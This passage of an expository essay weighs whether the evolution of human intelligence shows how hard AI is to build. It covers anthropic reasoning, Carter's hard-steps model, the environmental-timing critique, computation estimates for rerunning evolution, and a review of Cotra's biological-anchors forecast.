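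The most obvious objection is that no other lineage has reached human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom reply that the first species to develop technology may prevent others from doing so. Humans have driven many animals to extinction and occupy the niche that a second technological species would need. If this is typical, the first such species will find no equals, however easily its intelligence evolved. A clever species that couldn't make things might not displace its rivals, but most clever animals can handle tools, with whales and dolphins as possible exceptions.

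This reply explains why no other lineage has joined us at the human level, but it may be unnecessary because our species is so young. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten lineages have each spent 20 million years at about the level of a crow, and one of them, ours, went on to reach the human level. That is one success in a combined 200 million years. In the 300,000 years or so since our species appeared, the other nine would have had only 2.7 million more years in total. At the same rate, the chance of a second success in that time is a little over 1%, even if people had left them all undisturbed.

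Human interference can't explain why no crow or octopus developed technology ten million years ago, before people existed. If one had, its descendants might be asking this question instead of us, so it isn't surprising that we find ourselves first. The absence of earlier rivals is therefore weak evidence of how hard the last step to human-level intelligence was. The time it took for any species to get there is better evidence.

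## Whether the evolution of human intelligence was a rare accident

One objection to the argument from evolution is that everyone able to consider it would live on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if the odds of that were one in 10^1000. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Interviewing only lottery winners would give a similarly misleading idea of the chance of winning.

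### Reasoning from our own existence

Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from the fact that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main positions with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room. You know all this, and then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

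Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in some group, such as all intelligent beings. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. A low number is then strong evidence for heads, because everyone has a low number if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people do if it landed tails.

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) also counts your existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails creates 100 times as many people as heads, so before you learn your number, tails is 100 times as likely. A low number is 100 times as likely after heads, so once you learn that yours is low, heads and tails are equally likely.

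| Assumption | Chance of heads before you see your number | Chance of heads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

SSA supports the objection when applied to evolution. Whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, all evolved intelligent beings find that it evolved on their planet, so our existence doesn't favour either possibility. SIA strongly favours the easy case, because there should then be about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us as in the hard case, which multiplies the odds in its favour by 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all the other evidence favoured the hard case by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve.

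However, SIA doesn't favour the hypothesis that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, few civilisations would arise as late in their planet's life as ours did. If intelligence were very common, aliens might have colonised Earth before people evolved.

The case for SIA is that, as in ordinary statistics, a hypothesis gains support when it makes the data more likely, and your existence is part of your data. But many people distrust a principle that can settle a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. SIA also makes you certain that the universe contains infinitely many people like you, if you initially gave that idea any chance at all. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) adds that SIA would make it hard to refute a theory that every planet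 has 10^(10^100) copies on "other planes".

*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) proposes a rule that avoids this. The rule combines the chance that a particular observer exists with the chance of picking that observer from everyone who exists. A larger population raises the first chance and lowers the second by the same factor. If there are N suitable planets and each has a chance p of producing observers, the support that our existence gives to a value of p is proportional to 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance that anyone exists anywhere. This is close to zero when p is far below 1/N and nearly constant when p is well above it. So our existence is evidence only against values of p so low that the universe would probably have had no observers.

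This weakens the most extreme form of the objection. The observable universe has roughly 10^24 stars, so if the odds of intelligence evolving were one in 10^1000 per planet, it would almost certainly contain no intelligent life. However, the whole universe may be far larger than the part we can see, or even infinite. Odds of one in 10^20 are compatible with our existence even in the observable universe, but would still defeat the argument from evolution.

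Whitmire has argued that the objection misuses probability. According to *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026), Whitmire thinks we should use the probability that life on Earth had before it arose, when it was not yet certain. Life on Earth would then be evidence that life starts easily, and the same reasoning would apply to intelligence. But we ask about Earth only because we live here. Before life began, there was no reason to single Earth out from all the planets that stayed lifeless.

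### Carter's hard steps

The time intelligence took to evolve provides separate evidence. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in roughly another billion. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed in 1983 that the time intelligence took to evolve here is surprisingly close to the total time Earth will be habitable. Evolution and the ageing of stars seem largely unrelated, so intelligence should typically need either much less time than a planet has or much more.

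*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) uses the half-lives of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides to illustrate how unusual such a match is. Only 38 of them, or 1.3%, are within a factor of ten of Earth's orbital period, between a tenth of a year and ten years.

If intelligence typically evolved much faster than it did here, we should have found ourselves on a much younger Earth. Carter therefore concluded that it typically takes much longer. On most planets, time runs out before intelligence evolves, and on the few where it does evolve, it tends to appear late. To explain the delay, he proposed that our evolution included one or more hard steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he defines these as essential steps that are unlikely to occur in the time available.

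A short calculation gives the timing we should expect:

1. Suppose a hard step has a small, constant chance λ of happening in each unit of time. Its chance of happening by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small.
2. Two hard steps would both happen with a chance of about λ₁t × λ₂t. They have to happen in the right order, which halves the chance to λ₁λ₂t²/2.
3. For n steps in order, the chance is λ₁λ₂…λₙtⁿ/n!, so the chance of finishing by time t is proportional to tⁿ.
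4. Now consider only the planets that finish before their habitable period ends at time T. The share of them that finish by an earlier time t is (t/T)ⁿ.

The λs have cancelled out, so we can't infer how hard the steps were from when they occurred in a successful history. The steps fall like n random points in the habitable period. On average, they divide it into n + 1 equal parts, including the time left at the end. Any single history will be less regular, because random points often bunch together.

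Hanson (1998) illustrates this in *The Great Filter* with a person who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, one after another. The locks have one to five dials with ten numbers each, so they would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Almost everyone who tries this fails. Among the few who succeed, the two easiest locks take about their usual times, but the other three take 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours on average, with 0.24 hours left over. A lock that normally took a million years would take successful people about as long as the other hard locks.

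According to *New Hard Steps Results*, the statistician David Aldous extended the result to steps that become more likely over time and to histories with many branching paths. He also warned against relying too heavily on such simple models.

### How many hard steps could there have been?

The formula (t/T)ⁿ limits the number of hard steps, because with many of them we would expect to have arrived even closer to the end of Earth's habitable period. If Earth has 1.1 billion habitable years left, T is 5.6 billion years. With seven hard steps, (4.5/5.6)⁷, or just over 21%, of successful planets would have finished as early as ours. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of steps.

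| Hard steps | Average time left (billion years) | Chance of finishing as early as we did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 65% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 42% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.06 | about 1 in 3 billion |

Carter originally estimated one or two hard steps because he thought Earth would stay habitable for several billion more years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite later estimates of four to six, and one analysis that could not rule out 12. Hundreds of hard steps are not possible in this model. Luck may have got our ancestors past a few obstacles, but ordinary natural selection must have got them past the others in a reasonable time.

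Most of the hard steps may also be irrelevant to AI. Engineers don't have to recreate the origin of life or the complex cell. If there were seven steps and we appeared soon after the last, the other six should be scattered over the 4.5 billion years before us. On average, fewer than one of them would fall in the roughly 560 million years since our ancestors had only a very primitive nervous system.

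The limit is tighter for the six million years since our lineage split from the chimpanzees'. The chance that any of the other six steps fell in that period is about 6 × 6/4,500, or 0.8%. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one hard step happened in that time.

### Why one would be enough

The model easily allows one hard step to be recent, because everything after the last hard step is comparatively quick and observers should appear soon afterwards. Carter first suggested that the hard steps were the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) suggests a similar pair, the genetic code and symbolic language.

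One hard step could seriously weaken the argument from evolution, because the timing puts no upper limit on how hard the step was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe how human language could have been such a step. It might have required a particular combination of gene variants that had no benefit until all of them were present. Each extra yes-or-no requirement would halve the chance, so with 80 requirements it would be one in 2^80, or about one in 10^24.

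In that case, describing the step from an ape to a person would take only 80 bits of design information, but a blind search for those bits would fail on nearly every planet. Engineers could copy the combination from people if they understood it, but evolution's success would not be evidence that engineers could find it without copying it.

Brains grew gradually in several human lineages, which gives little sign of a long wait for one lucky change. But a change in how the brain handles language might not show up in a fossil skull.

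The limit on the number of recent steps also has two exceptions. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) modelled disasters that can undo a step by wiping out the organisms that made it. If disasters harm complex life more than simple life, hard steps in successful histories come faster towards the present. The past 500 million years could then contain more hard steps than Carter's model suggests, though six million years is still only about 1% of that period.

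Shulman and Bostrom describe the other loophole, which would leave no trace in the timing. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but only one design in a billion can evolve into a human-level brain. Whichever design appears first takes over and keeps others from evolving. Most planets would then never produce human-level intelligence, while the few that started with a suitable design would have a history just like ours. Engineers could also choose a design that can't reach human-level intelligence, but they can abandon it and start again.

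### The case that intelligent life is rare

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to measure how strongly the dates support Carter's argument. They considered up to four transitions: the origin of life, the first cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes), sexual reproduction and human intelligence. They initially assumed that the expected waiting time for each could be anywhere from 10^−14 to 10^10 billion years, giving equal weight to every factor of ten. They then updated these estimates using the dates of the transitions, and corrected for the fact that we could only find ourselves on a planet where all of them had happened. The table gives the probability they assigned to different chances of intelligence evolving within Earth's habitable lifetime.

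| Transitions in the model | Better than 1 in 100, before using the dates | Better than 1 in 100, after | Better than 1 in a trillion, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 25% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% | 0.22% | 5.9% |
| All four | 18% | 0.03% | 1.4% |

Around 60% of the initial weight for each transition was on waiting times shorter than Earth's habitable lifetime, so the starting assumptions were not especially pessimistic. The dates of the transitions ruled out nearly all of these shorter times, since a step that usually takes a million years should not have taken hundreds of millions. The dates ruled out none of the very long times, because a very hard step that succeeds within the habitable lifetime has much the same timing however hard it is.

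The answer still depends heavily on the longest waiting time the model allows, because, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge, the dates can't distinguish long waiting times from extremely long ones. They argue that optimists would have to set this limit unreasonably low. For example, someone using the three-transition model would have to assume that no transition takes more than about 40 billion years on average to give even 10% weight to intelligence having a better than one-in-ten chance of evolving. A second, independent origin of life or of eukaryotes would be much stronger evidence against the conclusion, because it would rule out extreme difficulty for that step.

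Brewer and colleagues agree that our appearance so near the end of Earth's habitable period favours the idea that intelligence evolves slowly, but they describe this evidence as weak.

Even if Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are right, the hard part may have had nothing to do with brains. Their final transition runs from an early stage of life (in some versions, the first eukaryotes) to human language, so a long wait could reflect the difficulty of producing the first animals, which engineers can skip. Hanson's argument from the apparent emptiness of space has a similar weakness. It implies that some part of the path from dead matter to a civilisation spreading through space is extremely unlikely, but that part could be the origin of life or something still ahead of us.

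### The case for environmental timing

*A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) rejects the assumption that the timescales of evolution and of the planet's history are unrelated. It proposes that there may have been no hard steps, and that each major transition happened fairly soon after the environment made it possible.

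Oxygen is their main example. Earth's early atmosphere had almost none. Oxygen became a permanent part of it between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, and reached roughly its present level only about 400 million years ago. People can't live permanently with less than 53 to 59% of today's oxygen, so Earth has been reliably suitable for us for only the last 9% of its history. Fire needs even more, about 88% of today's level. On this view, humans appeared late in Earth's history because the conditions we need developed late.

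Mills and colleagues also question whether the supposed hard steps happened only once. Supporters of the model treat uniqueness as a sign of improbability, but there are other ways to explain it:

- **Lost evidence.** Plants and most algae owe their photosynthesis to a bacterium that an ancestor absorbed over a billion years ago, and biologists long considered this a unique event. Then they found that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have heard of them.
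- **Competition.** The first organisms to make a transition may occupy the available niche and keep later ones out.
- **A changed environment.** Life produced the oxygen that destroyed the conditions in which life had begun, so it could not easily begin again.

They apply the same reasoning to people. Human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once among our extinct relatives, and our species may then have driven the others out. Neanderthals are the obvious candidate, but they shared a fairly recent ancestor with us, so they may have inherited the crucial change from it instead of evolving it separately.

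The dates don't clearly favour either model. Mills and colleagues list five popular candidates for hard steps: life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, eukaryotes, animals and humans. The gaps between them range from about 0.5 to 1.4 billion years, and Mills and colleagues accept that this fits Carter's model. But the spacing is more regular than chance would usually produce. If five random points divided 5.6 billion years into six gaps, all six would be at least half a billion years long only about 2% of the time. The regularity may partly reflect how people chose the five steps.

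Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already considered the oxygen explanation in 2021, testing a version of their model in which intelligence could evolve only after land vertebrates, and land vertebrates only after oxygen was high. This made quick transitions much more plausible, but the model still gave a probability of over 60% that the chance was less than one in a trillion. They also argue that a rival model has to explain the timing of every transition, including the earlier ones.

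Oxygen alone doesn't seem to explain when eukaryotes appeared. According to Mills and colleagues, there was enough oxygen for eukaryotes by about 2.2 billion years ago, but the oldest eukaryote fossils are some 500 million years younger. Eukaryotes may have evolved before the oldest known fossils, and the team suggests that temperature, nutrients and other conditions also mattered. That is plausible, but a model with so many possible causes of delay can fit almost any set of dates until researchers establish what conditions each transition required.

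Mills and colleagues say they have offered a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not disproved it. If they are right, telescopes should find oxygen-rich atmospheres on many Earth-like planets that are old enough. Under the hard-steps model, the chance of completing n hard steps in time t grows as tⁿ. Planets around red dwarfs, small stars that last around 200 times as long as Earth's habitable period, should therefore have an advantage of at least 40,000-fold with two hard steps. We orbit a different kind of star, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that something makes red dwarf planets very unsuitable for complex life.

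*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) says that the criticism reduced the impact of "Grabby Aliens", a model by Hanson and others of how civilisations spread through space.

The environmental explanation helps the argument from evolution, because a programmer doesn't have to wait for oxygen to build up in a planet's atmosphere. Mills and colleagues note that the rise of oxygen might itself have been unlikely. Intelligent life could then still be rare, but for a geological reason that has no bearing on how hard a mind is to design. Their model removes one reason for thinking the last step to human intelligence was improbable, but it doesn't show that the step was easy. If the step was improbable, the selection effect would still prevent us from seeing that.

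## The computation needed to repeat evolution

According to the argument from evolutionary algorithms, if the evolution of human intelligence was not a rare accident, a fast enough computer could repeat it. The computation this would take is a rough upper limit on what engineers would need to produce human-level intelligence. Estimates vary enormously, mainly because nobody knows how many operations match the work of one neuron or how much of the evolutionary process engineers could skip.

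### Rebuilding Shulman and Bostrom's estimate

Shulman and Bostrom leave out most of the history of life, since engineers can skip the evolution of cells, and consider only animals with nervous systems. The most expensive part of a genetic algorithm is usually testing the candidates. A test of intelligence would probably mean running each brain while it develops and learns, so Shulman and Bostrom count neurons instead of animals:

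1. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has 10^5 neurons, as a fruit fly does, they have 10^24 in total. This is generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand.
2. Multiplying by ten to cover all other animals gives 10^25. People made little difference, because before farming there were fewer than 10^7 of them, with under 10^18 neurons between them.
3. The next step is to multiply by the FLOPS needed to simulate one neuron in real time.
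4. Fitting a billion years into one year multiplies the result by another 10^9.

They estimate 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The upper end follows from the computing requirements they list, but the lower end does not. Their least demanding models, which treat groups of neurons together, need 100 to 1,000 times less computation than a simple model that uses 1,000 FLOPS per neuron. That is at least 1 FLOPS per neuron, so with 10^25 neurons the lower end should be 10^25 × 1 × 10^9, or 10^34 FLOPS. To get 10^31, each neuron would have to perform only one operation every 17 minutes.

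These figures are rates, so multiplying them by the 3.2 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives the total for the whole rerun. The table also includes figures for one human brain, assuming the same computation per neuron for its 86 billion neurons.

| Model of a neuron | FLOPS per neuron | One human brain (FLOPS) | Rerun of evolution (total FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated together | 1–10 | 10^11–10^12 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
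| Very simple | 1,000 | 9 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Electrically realistic | 1.2 million | 10^17 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Realistic, with many compartments | 1.2–12 billion | 10^20–10^21 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

The correction strengthens Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that a rerun is out of reach. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster every 6.7 years. At that pace, the fastest supercomputer would reach about 10^31 FLOPS after a century, which matches their lower figure but is only a thousandth of the corrected one.

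Nearly all of this computation takes place in insects. Repeating only the six million years since our lineage split from the chimpanzees' would take much less. If 10^7 individuals were alive at a time and each brain ran at 10^15 FLOPS, a common estimate for people today, the total would be about 2 × 10^36 FLOP. This probably overstates the computation needed, because early hominins had much smaller brains. But the rerun would have to start from a working copy of an ape's brain, and nobody has one.

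### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known estimates of this kind come from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. Her biological anchors are estimates based on biological quantities, such as the computation in one human lifetime.

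The lifetime anchor assumes that a machine could learn about as efficiently as a child. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOPS and a person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to become fully productive, the total is 10^24 FLOP. Cotra thought the methods of 2020 would need more, so she set her median about a thousand times higher, at 10^27. GPT-3 had been trained on as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*, had trained for 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also start with useful priors from evolution, which researchers would have to find or train into a machine.

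The evolution anchor includes the computation that produced those priors. Cotra assumes that the typical animal in evolutionary history was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm. At 10^4 FLOPS each, about 10^21 nematodes together perform 10^25 FLOPS. Over the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons evolved, that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

This is close to the corrected lower end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, but the agreement is partly a coincidence, because Cotra counts mostly nematodes while Shulman and Bostrom count mostly insects. Cotra's figure is equivalent to about 33 FLOPS for each of a nematode's 302 neurons. At that rate, the 10^24 insect neurons would perform three times as much computation as all the nematodes. If insects typically have only a few thousand neurons each, they would perform about a tenth as much as the nematodes. Either way, the total for nematodes and insects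 together would be at most a few times Cotra's figure.

The genome anchor assumes that researchers could search over compact recipes for a brain, as evolution did. Its model has one adjustable parameter for each of the 7.5 × 10^8 bytes in the human genome but runs at 10^16 FLOPS, ten times Cotra's estimate for a brain. Each training example lasts one to 32 years, typically about five, because natural selection acts on a genome over roughly a generation. With one example per parameter, training would take about 10^33 FLOP.

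Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a model. Each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per step, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks. Shuvaev and colleagues took a step in this direction by using small networks to generate larger ones, but the small networks were at most a few thousand times smaller. The genome anchor would require a factor of about 400,000, based on Cotra's estimate that an ordinary network of the necessary size would have 3 × 10^14 parameters.

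She also argued that, if the genome anchor were right, a model a tenth the size of a mouse's brain that could learn new video games as well as a person should have cost only about $2 million to train in 2020. Nobody had built one despite various attempts, and she took this as substantial evidence against the anchor.

Cotra gave most weight to three anchors that assume an ordinary neural network running at 10^16 FLOPS and use scaling laws to estimate how much data it needs. They differ in what she calls the effective horizon, which the research group Epoch AI explains as the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the system made it better or worse. Feedback on predicting the next word comes almost at once, while feedback on running a company might take years.

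| Anchor | Training computation (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^24, raised to 10^27 | 5% |
| Ordinary network, three horizons | 10^31 to 10^38 | 65% in total |
| Genome | about 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

### How much does one brain compute?

A brain doesn't perform floating-point operations, so researchers estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do the same tasks. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith compared four ways of making this estimate and consulted more than 30 experts. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, he concluded that 10^15 floating-point operations per second is more likely than not to be enough.

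But *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2024) points out that the estimates Carlsmith reviewed run from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second. With the lowest estimate, the lifetime anchor would be 10^21 FLOP, which is less than GPT-3 used, and with the highest it would be 7 × 10^30 FLOP.

Much of the disagreement is about how much detail a simulation of the brain needs. A human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each passing on a signal between 0.1 and 2 times a second. If one operation can represent each signal, the simulation needs between 10^13 and 2 × 10^15 FLOPS. It needs more if neurons combine their signals in complicated ways, as they seem to in the cortex.

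Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, measured how complicated a neuron is by training artificial networks to copy a simulated neuron's output, millisecond by millisecond. A single hidden unit could copy a very simple model neuron. Copying a detailed simulation of a large neuron from the cortex took a network with many layers, equivalent to about 600 to 900 simple neurons according to *In the Spotlight*, published by ELSC, the Hebrew University's brain research centre. If a simple neuron needs 1,000 FLOPS and all 16 billion neurons in the human cortex are as complicated as the large one, the cortex alone needs about 10^16 FLOPS.

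That is only ten times Carlsmith's figure, so the result is less alarming for AI than it first sounds. It could even lower the higher estimates. The preprint of *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* reports that the artificial network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed simulation it copied. The brain also may not use everything its neurons can do, and an engineer who wants to match a person's abilities doesn't need to reproduce every electrical pulse.

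### Reasons to raise or lower the evolution estimate

Neither estimate of evolution's computation includes the environment the animals lived in. Nuño Sempere objected that a neuron's activity depends on what the animal encounters, so a rerun of evolution would have to simulate the animals' surroundings too. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that, of two existing simulations, the video game *Minecraft* would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP to run for a billion years and a model of Earth's atmosphere about 4 × 10^29. Both figures are negligible compared with 10^41 FLOP, but the *Minecraft* figure is for a single copy of the game, which could not hold 10^21 worms.

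If simulating the surroundings instead took as much computation as simulating all the neurons, the total would only double. Each square metre of Earth's surface would get about 2 × 10^10 FLOPS, a twenty-fifth of what *Minecraft* needs. That might be enough for a crude world, but each worm's share would be only 10^4 FLOPS, too little to simulate a detailed body and everything it touches.

At the other extreme, a blogger writing as Meandering Moose estimated that simulating life and its environment at the level of molecules would take 10^60 FLOP. Even this allows only one operation per atom per second, which Ahuja and Schmidt think is far too few.

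Shulman and Bostrom doubt that such realism would help. Programs already learn by proving theorems or playing simple games, and an environment that rewards reasoning might produce reasoning sooner than one that also rewards speed, camouflage and resistance to disease. Researchers who wanted a realistic environment could let robots evolve in the real world, but that evolution couldn't run faster than real time, so important steps might take millions of years.

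Jennifer Lin raised a different objection, that a rerun of evolution must be able to produce the right kind of brain. Evolution could change how brain regions connect, how signals loop back and how the wiring changes during life. If the simulated genomes can't describe such designs, selection can't find them. Lin didn't quantify this problem, but it is more serious than the computation needed to simulate the environment, because more computation wouldn't solve it.

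The main reason to lower the estimate is that natural selection was not directed at producing intelligence. Many animals live in such danger that they die before better learning could help them. Lethal mutations keep recurring, and much of selection acts on the competition between parasites and immune systems. An engineer could avoid all of this, and could make the tests gradually harder so that the population doesn't stop improving. Cotra adds that wild populations are far larger than an efficient search would need, and that luck has a large effect on which animals survive.

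Shulman and Bostrom say we don't know whether a more efficient search would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Applied to Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, these reductions would leave 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 FLOP. The supercomputer that Shulman and Bostrom mention could perform 10^16 FLOP in one second. That can't realistically be enough to evolve a mind, but the example shows that Cotra's total is a poor guide to how much computation an efficient search would need.

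Ahuja and Schmidt tried to avoid counting animals by setting a ceiling based on energy. They adapted an estimate by Ege Erdil, who divided Earth's energy budget, about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, by the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information. After making large allowances for waste, Erdil arrived at 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical minimum with the energy people use per operation, reasoning that a person turns energy into computation more efficiently than the whole planet does. They report a ceiling of about 2 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's estimate.

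However, the inputs Ahuja and Schmidt describe seem to give a much higher ceiling. A person uses about 100 joules a second, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOPS performs about 10^13 operations per joule. Earth's energy budget over a billion years is 4 × 10^33 joules, and multiplying the two gives 4 × 10^46 FLOP. This is about two million times the reported ceiling and well above Cotra's estimate. Ahuja and Schmidt published their work as an unpolished draft and warned that treating sunlight as computation might be fundamentally flawed. Their lower figure is therefore not a good reason to reduce the evolution anchor.

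### Why didn't evolution make mice clever?

The lifetime anchor is the most optimistic of Cotra's six, and small animals provide one argument against it. Cotra thought the anchor would be most plausible if a network running at 10^11 or 10^12 FLOPS were enough, and she puts a mouse's brain at about 10^12. If a brain that small could support general intelligence, mice, and perhaps even bees, could apparently have evolved easily into animals that reason and make long-term plans, but they didn't.

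The argument gives some reason to doubt that a mouse-sized network could learn as a person does, since researchers would have to find a far more efficient design than evolution found in hundreds of millions of years. But it doesn't show that one human lifetime of computation is too little for general intelligence. A mouse's brain performs about 6 × 10^19 FLOP in a two-year life, some 16,000 times less than a person's brain performs by the age of 32. If general intelligence needs 10^24 FLOP, we would expect mice to have limited abilities.

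There are also reasons why mice did not evolve to be smarter. A mouse gains little from long-term planning if an owl will probably eat it within a year, and a better brain would use more energy and might take longer to mature. A small neural network can also learn from human writing, which a mouse cannot, and engineers can train it for thousands of mouse lifetimes. So a network the size of a mouse's brain might do things that no mouse could, even if its design were no better.

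Cotra's framework also implied that the AI models of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. She thought this was not obviously wrong. It is hard to check because GPT-3's abilities, such as writing essays, are so different from a mouse's, such as finding food and escaping from cats.

### Comparing the anchors with real training runs

Training GPT-3 took roughly 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the computation Cotra estimates for a human lifetime. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP according to Epoch AI, or about 20 lifetimes. Developers now rarely publish these figures, but outside estimates put GPT-4.5, from early 2025, at more than 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs have recently grown 3.6-fold a year. If they have grown at that rate since GPT-4, they would have reached about 2 × 10^27 FLOP by late 2026, which is about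 2,000 lifetimes and slightly above Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor.

Such a run would still use only as much computation as about three minutes of evolution at 10^25 FLOPS. GPT-4's training used the equivalent of two seconds. If researchers were no more efficient than natural selection, GPT-4 should have been about as capable as one of the first animals with neurons. For the kinds of task that language models do well, gradient-based training on human data is clearly far more efficient than rerunning evolution.

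The comparison slightly favors AI training, because evolution's total includes every failed design, while the figure for a training run leaves out the experiments that led to it. Even if those experiments used a thousand times as much computation as the largest run, the total would be 2 × 10^30 FLOP, still 50 billion times less than the evolution anchor. Engineers have avoided most of the extra computation by using their own intelligence to search for designs and by training models on text that people had already written.

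### What the forecast got wrong

Cotra used the anchors to predict when transformative AI would become affordable, and her median date was in the early 2050s. In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed that prediction. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, considers most of its assumptions sound but its date about twenty years too late. (The post gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's report gives 10^41.)

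The main error was underestimating the growth of "effective" computation, which has little to do with biology. Effective computation combines growth in hardware with algorithmic progress, since researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 update of her model, expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year. According to Alexander, it actually grew 10.7-fold a year, as computation grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became three times as efficient. The forecast had allowed for algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year.

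Differences in growth rate compound quickly. An increase of 12 orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, but about 12 years at 10.7-fold. When John Crox put the newer numbers into Davidson's model, the predicted date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't test their improvements on a system that didn't exist yet. Later research found that the rate can differ tenfold between tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task for which researchers had already made most of the simple improvements, while the most advanced AI still had plenty of room for them. Cotra said she spent less time on this part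 of the model than on any other.

Another weakness is in Cotra's anchors, which allow for machines being less efficient than brains, partly by comparing human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020 in particular. The objection seems right, and it matters because the model then subtracts the algorithmic progress made since 2020. Without a starting point specific to 2020, that subtraction doesn't give an estimate for any particular year.

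The evolution anchor had little effect on the forecast's date. Alexander reports that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that a single anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, gives almost the same date as all six together. So the forecast's error is not evidence about how much computation evolution used.

### Yudkowsky's objection to the whole method

Yudkowsky rejected the anchors in 2021, arguing that AI would come from new methods whose computing needs nobody could calculate from the brain or from existing programs. Giving more computing power to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, would never have turned it into GPT-3. Alexander had earlier compared the anchors to a Victorian scientist trying to predict the invention of spaceships by extrapolating the growth in ship size, with the size of the Moon as the anchor.

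According to *Bio Anchors*, a page about the debate, Yudkowsky suggested that if someone insisted on using biology to estimate the computation needed for training, the answer might fall between evolution, which eventually reaches something good by blind chance, and a human childhood, in which an intelligent learner gets as much as it can from its experience. He expected new methods to move AI from the first towards the second, and so to reduce the computation needed sooner than Cotra predicted.

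Alexander concludes that Yudkowsky was right about the date but that the new method had not appeared by early 2026. The largest change since 2020 came in about 2024, when models began to use much more computation to reason before they answer. Alexander doesn't count this as the kind of breakthrough Yudkowsky had in mind, though some of Yudkowsky's defenders do. Such changes may not change the forecasts much. Shulman thinks researchers find good algorithms fairly soon after they have enough computing power to run them, so growth in hardware sets the pace even when the methods change.

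## From larger brains to larger neural networks

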